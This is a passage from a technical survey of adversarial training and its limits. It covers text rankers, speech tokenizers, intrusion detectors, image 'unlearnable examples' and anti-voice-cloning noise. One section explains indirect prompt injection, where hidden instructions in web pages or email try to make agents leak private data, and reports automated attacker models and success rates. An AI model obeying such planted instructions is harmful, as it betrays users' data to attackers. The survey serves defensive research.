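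### Swapped words and inserted sentences

Elimadi measured robustness with the attack used in training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, asked whether training against one kind of text attack also protects against others. They studied three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which rank those passages; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. An attack on a scoring model has clearly worked if an irrelevant passage comes first, while an attack on a chatbot can be hard to judge because people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

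To train against word swaps, they made one HotFlip swap in each text and added a penalty to the loss if the altered text $x'$ scored higher than the original $x$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. They used the same penalty for inserted sentences. Embedding PGD took one step from a random start. A combined version used all of these methods and also trained on crude edits such as misspellings.

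The results for the reranker show how specific the protection was:

| Training | Word swaps that succeed | Average number of edits | Inserted sentences that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| Word swaps | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| Embedding PGD | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% |
| Inserted content | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |

The number of edits an attack needed is a better guide to robustness against swaps than the success rate, because the test allowed up to 512 edits and most attacks eventually succeeded. The inserted sentences were unrelated to the query, and an insertion counted as a success if it raised a relevant passage's score at all.

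Training on word swaps nearly tripled the number of edits an attacker needed, but inserted sentences worked as well as before. Training on inserted content almost eliminated that attack but made word swaps slightly easier. Protection carried over better with the reward model, where training on inserted content raised the number of edits needed for a word-swap attack from 94 to 142, a larger increase than embedding PGD produced.

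Combined training was usually the strongest method, and it also slightly improved the ordinary performance of retrievers and rerankers. Tamber and colleagues tested the reward model with combined training in its normal job, rating answers while a chatbot trains. The chatbot is a kind of attacker because it learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A language-model judge preferred the chatbot trained with this reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the standard reward model in 40% to 43%. The gain was small, but the reward model's training had not included this kind of attack.

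### Speech

A recording is a list of numbers that can change continuously, so PGD needs less adapting for speech than for text. The loss measures wrong words in speech recognition and mistaken identity in speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. The allowed change is harder to define, because a noise that is inaudible under a loud vowel may be obvious in a pause. A cap on the change to each value of the sound wave doesn't account for this difference, so some attacks also use a model of human hearing to penalise noise that the speech wouldn't cover up.

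In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) combined both limits in an attack on speech tokenizers, which turn sound into the units that many speech recognisers and audio chatbots work with. They computed the perturbations on a few speech models and tested them on seven other recognition systems. On one set of English recordings, these systems got 2% to 4% of words wrong without the perturbations and 20% to 64% wrong with them. Random noise of about the same strength left the error rate below 7%.

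They then trained a more robust tokenizer in two stages. First, it learned to reconstruct clean speech from recordings with random noise, while keeping its internal representation close to the one that Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, produces for the clean recording. Then they fine-tuned it on 2,000 attacked recordings, again with clean speech as the target. They tested the tokenizer by feeding its output to a small language model that had to understand spoken commands. StableToken, in the first row, is an earlier tokenizer designed to withstand noise.

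| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Attacked speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| New tokenizer, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| New tokenizer, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken handled random noise almost perfectly but still failed on most attacked commands. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same pattern with random changes to images of digits. Fine-tuning on attacked speech raised the score under attack by 15.5 points but lowered it under random noise by 3.6 points.

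The 77.9 is probably too optimistic, because the same attack produced both the training and the test perturbations. Zhang and colleagues computed them on other models, so the training did not include a search for the perturbations that most harm the tokenizer itself. An adaptive attack on the finished tokenizer could well find more damaging ones. The training also aimed to preserve what a speaker says, so there is little reason to expect it to protect speaker verification from noise that changes who seems to be speaking. Some protections against voice cloning rely on that kind of noise.

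### Network traffic

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and flags connections that look like attacks. Many classify each connection using summary data such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. An attacker wants to alter a malicious connection just enough for the system to label it normal.

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested fifteen network intrusion detection models against eight attack methods, computing the perturbations on one neural network and trying them on the other models. On average, 56% of the perturbed attack records passed as normal before adversarial training, and 25% did afterwards. The abstract gives the first figure as 41%, but only 56% fits the combined robustness score that Alatawi calculates from it.

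The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the original models chose between "normal" and "attack", while Alatawi let the adversarially trained ones also choose "adversarial", the label for perturbed attack records. An attack succeeded only if the model labelled it "normal". A model could therefore do well by detecting traces that the attack software leaves in a record, without getting any better at recognising the underlying attack. Such traces clearly exist, since a separate classifier could identify with 97% accuracy which of the eight methods had altered a record. The network that learned to read labels from FGSM perturbations used a similar shortcut.

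The improvement was also uneven. After adversarial training, only 3% of FGSM examples and 5% of PGD examples got through, but so did 44% of examples from an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries and 39% from one that minimises the largest change to any measurement. A simple combination of standard models let through only 9% of examples from that last attack. Combining many adversarially trained models worked best, with an average attack success rate of 3%, though 27% of the query-based examples still got through.

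All these perturbations change numbers in the summaries. A real attacker has to change the traffic itself, and some of the altered summaries may describe traffic that nobody could send. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the models respond to odd inputs than of how hard it would be to break into a network.

### Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

The speech and traffic models faced perturbations made in advance on other models. AI agents, which read email, browse the web and take actions for a user, face people who can keep rewording an attack until it works. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, hoping an agent will read and obey it. The attacker isn't limited to small changes and can write anything in the part they control, but the agent should still do what the user asked.

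Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the attacker's problem as finding one text that works for many users, whose requests and private data the attacker can't see. PGD fits a separate perturbation to each image. The result of an attack also gives less information than an ordinary loss, because the agent either sends the private data to the attacker or doesn't. Since an attacker outside the model has no useful gradient, most of their attacks use language models to propose a wording, check the result and revise it.

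To train Gemini 2.5, the team first generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email. They ran their automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, and paired each one with a response that ignored it and carried out the user's request. These responses came from a model given an extra warning, so they stayed close to its usual way of answering. The team then fine-tuned the model on the pairs and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying a correct response.

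OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker as well. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that an attack on a browser agent may need tens or hundreds of steps to succeed, and that the signal of success or failure comes only at the end. The attacker model tries an instruction on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the instruction. OpenAI then trains the real agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it, much as in the original training loop for images.

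In 2026 OpenAI began training attacker and defender models together. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes rewarding an attacker model for each successful attack, and a varied group of defender models for resisting attacks and completing the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could win by refusing to do anything. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) that training both sides is difficult because each has several properties to improve at once.

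OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. That model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks in the category OpenAI calls direct prompt injections. The test scenarios were kept out of training, but GPT-Red had also produced the training attacks, so the figure doesn't show how the model would do against a very different attacker. For indirect prompt injections, OpenAI reports only that accuracy was above 97% on several of its tests.

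Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for refusing to follow instructions planted in simulated web pages. An attacker with 100 attempts per test scenario had a success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, compared with 13.8% against the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in many ways, so adversarial training may account for only part of the difference. Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan web pages for suspicious text, lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%.

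Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say their training left ordinary abilities intact. Shi and colleagues support this with a public leaderboard score that matched those of other top models. The score rules out serious damage, but not a loss like the one in Elimadi's year test, because nobody reports what the same model would have scored without adversarial training.

### How far the protection extends

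Adversarial training protects best against new examples of the attack used in training. Google DeepMind's tests show how quickly that protection can weaken when the attack changes. The team first tried 1,799 prompts with hidden instructions tuned to fool the previous model, Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5, even though they involved tools left out of the adversarial training. The team then adapted the attacks to Gemini 2.5 and ran them again. Two of the three methods below search for natural wording, and the third searches through random tokens.

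| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP, natural wording | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor Critic, natural wording | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search, random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP, natural wording | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor Critic, natural wording | 96.8% | 59.6% |
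| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search, random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points. Protection against random tokens carried over completely to the calendar, but protection against the strongest natural-language attack hardly did. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have offset some of the gain, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow hidden ones better.

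Even these tests used the same three attack methods as the training. Shi and colleagues say that their training may also help against other methods, but that nobody can measure protection against unknown attacks. Protection has often failed to carry over to other kinds of change that have been tested, such as the inserted sentences that Tamber and colleagues used. In images, it has also often failed to carry over to attacks that make large changes to a few pixels.

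A trainer can widen the protection by including more kinds of attack, as in Tamber and colleagues' combined training, but only to attacks the trainer has thought of or can get another model to discover. GPT-Red looks promising for discovering them. It found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers, and an early version discovered a type of attack that was new to OpenAI. That type succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6.

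Robustness also depends on where the model is working. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 found that an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Later models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks still succeeded within 15 attempts.

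Developers therefore add other defences. In the calendar test, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Adding an instruction not to reveal private information after reading untrusted text reduced this to 6.2%. The same instruction reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no such adversarial training, so the instruction accounted for most of the reduction in this test. Shi and colleagues caution that it may work less well against longer attacks than against their simple one-step ones.

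## 2021 to 2026: training on images that their owners have protected

In 2021, several groups showed that a data owner can make a collection of photographs nearly useless for standard training by adding faint perturbations, and that adversarial training reverses most of this effect. Owners have since looked for perturbations that survive adversarial training, while trainers have tried other ways to overcome the protection.

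The measure of protection is the trained model's clean accuracy, which is low if the protection worked. Unauthorised trainers are usually not interested in robustness and use adversarial training only so that the model learns from the content of the photographs.

### Noise that makes photographs look already learned

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds noise that lowers an image's training loss. With the cross-entropy loss, a training step pushes up the correct label's score with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the network already gives that label. The strength is 0.9 when that probability is 10%, and 0.01 when it is 99%. If the noise brings the loss close to zero, the image has almost no influence on training, so the network learns little from what it shows.

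The owner finds this error-minimising noise with a network of their own, called the surrogate, by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho_u} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner step of this objective minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it as adversarial training does, so PGD can solve it with the direction of each step reversed. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained the surrogate for ten steps on the current noisy images, adjusted the noise on every image with 20 PGD steps, and repeated both stages until the surrogate misclassified fewer than 1% of the noisy images. They kept the training between adjustments short because a surrogate that had already learned the photographs would have a low loss without any noise, leaving little for the noise to reduce.

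When a stranger trains a network on protected photographs, its loss starts high, as it would on any others. The protective noise works because the network can learn to predict the labels from it more easily than from the photographs' content. Once the network has linked the noise to the labels, its loss drops sharply and it learns little else.

The noise can be sample-wise, with a different pattern for each image, or class-wise, with one pattern added to every image in a class. At a defensive radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on protected CIFAR-10 photographs reached 19.93% clean accuracy with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, compared with about 95% for unprotected photographs. Random guessing would give 10%. Three other network designs trained on photographs with the same noise reached no more than 29%. Even random class-wise noise eventually spoiled the training, but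 a trainer could avoid the damage by stopping after about 15 passes through the data.

Class-wise noise takes less work to make and holds up better against data augmentation, but it is easier to notice. Mixup, an augmentation technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy to 58.51% with sample-wise noise but only to 17.63% with class-wise noise. Adversarial training at 8/255 raised accuracy to about 85%.

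### Noise that teaches the wrong class

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used noise that raises the loss. Ideally, an owner would choose the noise that most harms the finished network's accuracy on clean photographs, but computing the gradient for that would mean working back through an entire training run. Fowl and colleagues instead trained one network on clean photographs, made ordinary adversarial examples for it with 250 PGD steps, and published these with their original labels.

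On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, this error-maximising noise cut a new ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%. Random noise of the same size left it at 90.52%. Accuracy below random guessing suggests that the network learned something systematically wrong.

Suppose the owner perturbs a photograph of a dog until the first network classifies it as a cat. The perturbation adds faint features that the network associates with cats, but the published label is still "dog". A new network trained on many such photographs learns to associate these features with dogs, so it labels clean photographs of cats as dogs. To test this explanation, Fowl and colleagues perturbed all the images in each class towards one fixed wrong class, and found that new networks confused the same pairs of classes. They also relabelled the perturbed images with the classes that the first network had assigned, which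 raised the new network's accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. An unauthorised trainer can't relabel the images this way without a network like the owner's, which takes clean photographs to train.

Targeting fixed wrong classes made more difference on ImageNet, where a network trained on clean photographs reached 66.56% accuracy. Training on photographs with targeted noise reduced this to 1.45%, and untargeted noise reduced it to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that without fixed targets, the attack pushes most images towards a few of the 1,000 classes, so the added features are poor predictors of the label and the network doesn't learn to use them.

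Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples with their original labels, but it has the opposite effect because its perturbations change in every round, leaving the network no fixed pattern to learn. The owner's perturbations never change, so the network can learn them. A ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly but only 6.16% of the clean originals.

Huang and colleagues had reported that sample-wise error-maximising noise did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues probably got a different result because their noise was stronger. They used far more PGD steps than the 20 Huang and colleagues used, and they also prepared the noise for data augmentation. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that the noise behind the 6.25% result does less harm if the trainer makes fewer passes through the data.

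Fowl and colleagues then tried seven countermeasures against the fixed-target noise. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.01%, while the other six, including blurring, random noise and Mixup, all left it below 25%.

### A theorem in the trainer's favour

The two kinds of noise work in opposite directions, yet adversarial training defeats both. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Let $x_i$ be an original photograph with label $y_i$, and $\hat x_i$ the protected version. If every $\hat x_i$ lies within $\epsilon$ of its original, then for any parameters $\theta$

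$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\hat x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

The left side is the ordinary loss on the original photographs, which the trainer has never seen. Adversarial training lowers the right side, which is the worst-case loss around the protected photographs.

The proof uses the perturbation $\delta_i = x_i-\hat x_i$, which turns the protected photograph back into the original. Its size is at most $\epsilon$, so the maximum covers it. The loss at this perturbation is $L(\theta,x_i,y_i)$, so the maximum is at least this large. The inequality therefore holds for each photograph, and averaging over all of them gives the theorem.

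Suppose the owner changes a colour value from 100 to 107, with a defensive radius of 8. A trainer who uses the same radius prepares the network for every value from 99 to 115, which includes 100. The trainer doesn't need to know the original value.

Tao and colleagues state the result for whole populations of photographs instead of a finite training set, but the reasoning is the same. The theorem holds for any noise within the radius, including error-minimising and error-maximising noise. They also proved that adversarial training improves clean accuracy in a simplified classification task with reliable and weak features, whether the owner reverses the weak features or exaggerates them.

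The experiments covered six kinds of protective noise on CIFAR-10, with both radii at 8/255. Standard training on the protected photographs gave between 9% and 61% clean accuracy, depending on the noise. Adversarial training on them gave between 83% and 87%, compared with 85.18% for adversarial training on clean photographs. In most cases, training with random noise of the same size was hardly better than standard training.

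These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The inequality also holds if the loss counts errors, so a network that classifies half the protected photographs correctly under the worst allowed perturbations must classify at least half the originals correctly. Adversarially trained networks often have a robust accuracy of around 50% at this radius, so the theorem would guarantee only about 50% accuracy on the originals, far below the 83% to 87% measured. Training with PGD doesn't strictly ensure even that much, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

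The theorem also holds for other ways of measuring a change, which can help a trainer who knows where the misleading clue is. Tao and colleagues used pictures of a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph, where both halves indicated the label. Standard networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, so their accuracy fell to chance when the digits were random. Adversarial training that let each pixel change by up to 0.3 didn't help. Tao and colleagues then allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph. One network trained this way correctly classified 91.2% of pictures with random digits, compared with 49.1% after standard training.

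### A training radius that is too small or too large

The theorem gives no guarantee when the training radius is smaller than the defensive radius. In the example above, training with a radius of 4 covers the values from 103 to 111, a range that excludes the original value of 100. The network could then have a low worst-case loss around the protected photographs and still fail on the originals.

If the radius is too large, the guarantee still holds but is weaker, because the maximum covers more perturbations and the bound rises. The network also becomes less accurate. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs was 94.66% accurate with standard training, 89.51% with adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, and 84.79% at 8/255.

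The trainer therefore wants the smallest radius that still overcomes the noise, which is often well below the defensive radius. Tao and colleagues capped the owner's total change to each image at 0.5 and found that the best training radius was about 0.4 for computed class-wise noise, 0.25 for computed sample-wise noise and 0.1 for random class-wise noise. So it can be enough for a trainer to make the noise a less dependable clue than the content, without being able to reverse it completely.

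Huang and colleagues tried to protect their photographs by making the noise larger. They used a defensive radius of 24/255, three times the training radius of 8/255, but the adversarially trained network still reached 79% accuracy. Fu and colleagues made their own version of error-minimising noise at 16/255 and held accuracy to 64.71% at the same training radius. The larger noise gave weaker protection, so the ratio between the two radii can't be the only factor, and the way each group made the noise presumably matters too.

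### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

The owner can respond if the trainer uses a radius smaller than the defensive one. Error-minimising noise is meant to make images look already learned, and Fu and colleagues first examined why it fails. During adversarial training on protected photographs, the loss stayed much higher than in standard training, and it came to match the loss on clean photographs as the training radius grew. The trainer's perturbations had cancelled the noise's effect.

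They therefore included the trainer's perturbation in the owner's objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\min_{\|\delta_i^u\|_\infty\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le\rho_a} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^u+\delta_i^a,\,y_i)$$

The maximum represents the trainer, who perturbs the protected photograph to raise the loss. The inner minimum represents the owner, who looks for noise $\delta_i^u$ that keeps the loss low even after the trainer's perturbation $\delta_i^a$. The outer minimum represents training the surrogate. Fu and colleagues call the result robust error-minimising noise.

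This can't work if $\rho_u \le \rho_a$. Whatever noise the owner chooses, the trainer is then allowed to pick $\delta_i^a = -\delta_i^u$, which cancels it and leaves the original photograph. The maximum is therefore at least the loss on the original. Since this is true for every choice the owner could make, it is also true for the best one:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i^u\|_\infty\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|\delta_i^a\|_\infty\le\rho_a} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^u+\delta_i^a,\,y_i)\;\ge\;L(\theta,x_i,y_i)$$

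In other words, Tao and colleagues' theorem implies that the owner's noise can't make a photograph look more learned than the original. If $\rho_u$ is 8/255 and $\rho_a$ is 4/255, the trainer can undo only half of the largest changes, so the protection may still work. The inequality also doesn't rule out protection that tries to keep the trainer's worst-case loss high instead of low. Tao and colleagues' bound still holds in that case, but a high bound guarantees little about accuracy on the originals.

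Trainers also crop and flip images at random, which can spoil noise that depends on exact pixel positions. Fu and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over random transformations when adjusting the noise, much as Athalye and colleagues had averaged gradients to defeat randomised defences.

The averaging makes the noise slow to compute. For each batch, the owner adjusts the noise in ten steps. Each step uses five random transformations, and each transformation needs a ten-step PGD attack followed by one more gradient. That adds up to 550 gradient computations before the surrogate's own update. Preparing the surrogate for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimising noise.

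### Results at a defensive radius of 8/255

The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 that Fu and colleagues trained on fully protected CIFAR-10 photographs at several training radii. Neural tangent noise is the kind that Hapuarachchi and Xiong reviewed. The robust noise was designed for a training radius of 4/255.

| Protective noise | 0 (standard training) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
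|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 93.74% | 92.37% | 90.90% | 89.51% |
| Error-minimising | 13.20% | 22.08% | 71.43% | 87.71% | 88.62% |
| Error-maximising, fixed targets | 22.51% | 92.16% | 90.53% | 89.55% | 88.02% |
| Neural tangent | 16.27% | 41.53% | 85.13% | 89.41% | 88.96% |
| Robust | 27.09% | 28.21% | 30.69% | 35.80% | 48.16% |
| Robust, made without random transformations | 18.55% | not tested | 91.76% | not tested | 89.41% |

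Each of the three older kinds of noise held the accuracy of standard training below 23% but lowered that of adversarial training at 4/255 by less than two percentage points. Adversarial training at 1/255, an eighth of the defensive radius, was enough to overcome error-maximising noise. The best accuracy that adversarial training reached against this noise was 92.16%, only 2.5 points below standard training on clean photographs.

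All of these recoveries came at half the defensive radius or less, where Tao and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee. They show a weakness in those particular kinds of noise, which an owner can avoid by using robust noise. At 4/255, robust noise held accuracy to 48.16%, about 41 points below the result for clean photographs. Almost all of that protection depended on the random transformations, since accuracy was 89.41% when the noise was made without them.

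The owner also has to guess the training radius. Robust noise designed for a radius of 2/255 held accuracy to 25.41% when the trainer used that radius, but accuracy reached 75.14% when the trainer used 4/255. Designing for a larger radius weakens protection against standard training, where robust noise let accuracy reach 27.09%, about twice the figure for ordinary error-minimising noise.

The trainer can respond by raising the radius further, but these tests stop at 4/255. At 8/255 the theorem applies again, and adversarial training on clean photographs still gives 84.79%, so the trainer would lose only about five more points of accuracy. Fu and colleagues also tested noise at 16/255, which is easier to see, but again they raised the training radius only to half the noise's radius. At that setting, the robust noise held accuracy to 36.37%.

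Fu and colleagues made their noise with a ResNet-18, and it did little against a different design, DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% accuracy when trained on protected photographs and 83.27% when trained on clean ones. Blurring also weakened the noise. When they smoothed photographs protected at 16/255 before adversarial training, accuracy rose from 36.37% to between 62% and 69%, depending on the filter. Clean photographs smoothed the same way gave 75% to 78%. A trainer can try all of these methods on the same downloaded files, and the owner can't change the noise in copies that others already have.

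Even protection that fails this way forces the trainer to use adversarial training, which takes more computation and lowers accuracy. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, adversarial training at 4/255 reduced clean accuracy from 80.66% to 66.62% when the training images had no protective noise, and to 63.40% when they had error-minimising noise. Fowl and colleagues cite a larger loss on the full ImageNet, from 76.13% to 47.91%. A trainer who needs high accuracy may therefore prefer to look for unprotected photographs.

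### Datasets that are only partly protected

An unauthorised trainer who collects photographs from many people will usually have some clean ones. An owner then cares whether the protected photographs add anything to what the trainer could learn from the clean ones. The table compares training on all the photographs with training on the clean ones alone, using CIFAR-10 and a defensive radius of 8/255. The standard-training figures are from Huang and colleagues, who used sample-wise error-minimising noise. The adversarial-training figures are from Fu and colleagues, who used robust noise and a training radius of 4/255.

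| Share protected | Standard training, all photographs | Standard training, clean ones only | Adversarial training, all photographs | Adversarial training, clean ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% | 89.60% | 88.17% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% | 89.34% | 86.76% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% | 89.61% | 85.07% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% | 88.09% | 79.41% |
| 100% | 19.93% | none left | 48.16% | none left |

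With standard training, the protected photographs added between 0.5 and 2.6 points. The network did well because of the clean photographs, so the noise still mostly protected the people who had used it. With adversarial training, the protected photographs added up to 8.7 points, even though their noise was designed for this training radius. Robust noise that worked well on a fully protected dataset failed once a fifth of the photographs were clean. The network may learn enough from the clean photographs to recognize the same content under the noise. At a training radius of 2/255, the robust noise worked better, and the protected 80% added nothing.

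Protection can also work for one person within a large collection if it covers all of that person's photographs. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. A face-recognition network trained on the dataset then identified those 50 with 16% accuracy, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the accuracy for protected people to 8% in the same setting. The protection was much weaker against face verification, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, because the network had learned from the unprotected people how to compare faces and could then compare the protected ones too. Both groups used standard training in these tests.

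### Later protections and other ways around them

Fu and colleagues' method simulates the trainer's attack twice, once when updating the surrogate and once when adjusting the noise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, tested the two simulations together and separately on CIFAR-10, with noise at 8/255 and adversarial training at 4/255. Using both held accuracy to 46.72%, close to Fu and colleagues' own result. Simulating the attack only when adjusting the noise gave almost no protection, with an accuracy of 88.28%. Simulating it only when updating the surrogate held accuracy to 37.90%, so the simulation in the noise step, which takes a lot of computation, had weakened the protection.

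Liu and colleagues suggest that worst-case perturbations are too similar, so the noise becomes fitted to a narrow set of them. Using random perturbations instead when adjusting the noise lowered accuracy to 30.26% and cut the time needed to make the noise from 22 hours to 6. In their main comparison, accuracy was 31.92% with their noise and 48.16% with Fu and colleagues' noise. They too assume that the defensive radius is larger than the training radius.

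Another later method, the one-pixel shortcut, visibly changes a single pixel. The change can far exceed an ordinary training radius such as 8/255, in which case Tao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it.

Trainers have also found methods that don't use adversarial training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, noticed that networks learn some real content from protected photographs before they start relying on the noise. In one run, accuracy on clean test photographs rose for the first three passes through the data, then dropped while accuracy on the protected training photographs rose sharply.

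The researchers also found that the layers closest to the input matter most. They copied these layers from a network trained on clean photographs into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on protected photographs. This network did better on clean photographs than one into which they had copied the final layers instead. If the first layers respond mainly to the noise, the later layers have little else to learn from.

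Dang and colleagues' method, progressive staged training, checks how tightly the network's internal signals cluster by class. Very tight clusters early in training suggest that the network is relying on the protective noise. The method then returns to an earlier saved copy and lowers the learning rate, starting with the layers closest to the input. Dang and colleagues report that this defeated every leading protection they tested, including robust noise. Other trainers have used stronger data augmentation, or diffusion models that filter out the noise. So noise that survives adversarial training may still fail against another method.

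*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, November 2025) makes the noise differently, by raising the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. If 70% of the images with a certain appearance are cats and 30% are dogs, the best possible guess for that appearance is wrong 30% of the time. The method changes each colour value by at most 8/255 to make images of different classes more similar and so harder to tell apart. It measures their similarity using the internal signals of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

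The method did especially well on partly protected data. With half the CIFAR-10 photographs protected, standard training on the full set gave 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% for the clean half alone, so a trainer who could tell which photographs were protected would leave them out. Huang and colleagues' noise had instead raised accuracy to 92.51% in the same test. With every photograph protected, standard training gave 28.12%.

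"Provably" in the title means that the method is guaranteed not to lower the estimated Bayes error of the protected photographs. It doesn't guarantee that a model trained on them will have low accuracy on clean photographs, so the case for the method rests on its experiments. Suppose one class is spread evenly between 0 and 4 on a line and another between 6 and 10. The owner moves every point two units towards the other class, so the classes now cover 2 to 6 and 4 to 8. They overlap between 4 and 6, and the Bayes error rises from zero to 25%. But the best dividing point for the moved data is still between 4 and 6, and any point in that range separates the original classes perfectly.

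Against this noise, adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting model largely unusable because standard training on clean photographs gives about 95%. Part of that gap comes from adversarial training itself, which left Fu and colleagues' networks at 84.79% to 89.51% on clean photographs, depending on the radius. By that rough comparison, the noise lowered accuracy by about 10 to 15 points. Adversarial training still scored 46 points higher than standard training on the same protected photographs.

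## 2021 to 2026: perturbing speech to prevent voice cloning

Someone can clone a voice either by training a model on recordings of it or by giving an already trained model a few seconds of them. Voice recordings therefore need protection against both uses, whereas photographs need it only against training. Adversarial training can help only a cloner who trains a model, so whether it can help against a protection depends on which kind of cloning the protection targets.

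### How speech reaches a model

A recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that trace the air pressure at the microphone, usually scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At 16,000 numbers per second, five seconds of speech is a list of 80,000. Most cloning systems convert this list into a mel-spectrogram before they analyse the voice:

1. Cut the waveform into short overlapping windows. With windows of 512 numbers (32 milliseconds) starting every 256 numbers, five seconds gives about 310 windows.
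2. Measure how strong each frequency is in each window.
3. Combine neighbouring frequencies into bands, for example 80 of them, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, much as human hearing is.

The result is a grid of about 310 by 80 numbers. A separate network called a speaker encoder reduces the grid to a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps 256 numbers that should be similar for all recordings of one person. A generator combines this embedding with new text to produce a new mel-spectrogram, and a program called a vocoder turns that into sound.

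The owner publishes a waveform, so a protective perturbation must still work after the waveform is converted to a spectrogram. Gradients pass back through this conversion, so PGD can adjust the waveform directly. Some methods instead perturb the spectrogram and convert it back to sound before publication.

### Fine-tuning and zero-shot cloning

In zero-shot cloning, the attacker gives a trained model a few seconds of the victim's speech. The model computes a speaker embedding from this sample and uses it to generate speech, while its parameters stay fixed. In fine-tuning, the attacker continues training a speech model on the victim's recordings, which requires more audio. The smallest fine-tuning set in one study discussed below had 117 recordings totaling 16 minutes.

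Adversarial training changes a model's parameters, which zero-shot cloning leaves fixed. A zero-shot attacker can clean the recording or switch to another model, perhaps one that its developer made robust using other people's voices. The attacker has to fine-tune a model to train it adversarially on the victim's own recordings, so any success adversarial training had on protected photographs can carry over to speech only with fine-tuning.

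### Three measures

Word error rate measures intelligibility. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the researchers compare its transcript with the correct text of $N$ words:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{N}$$

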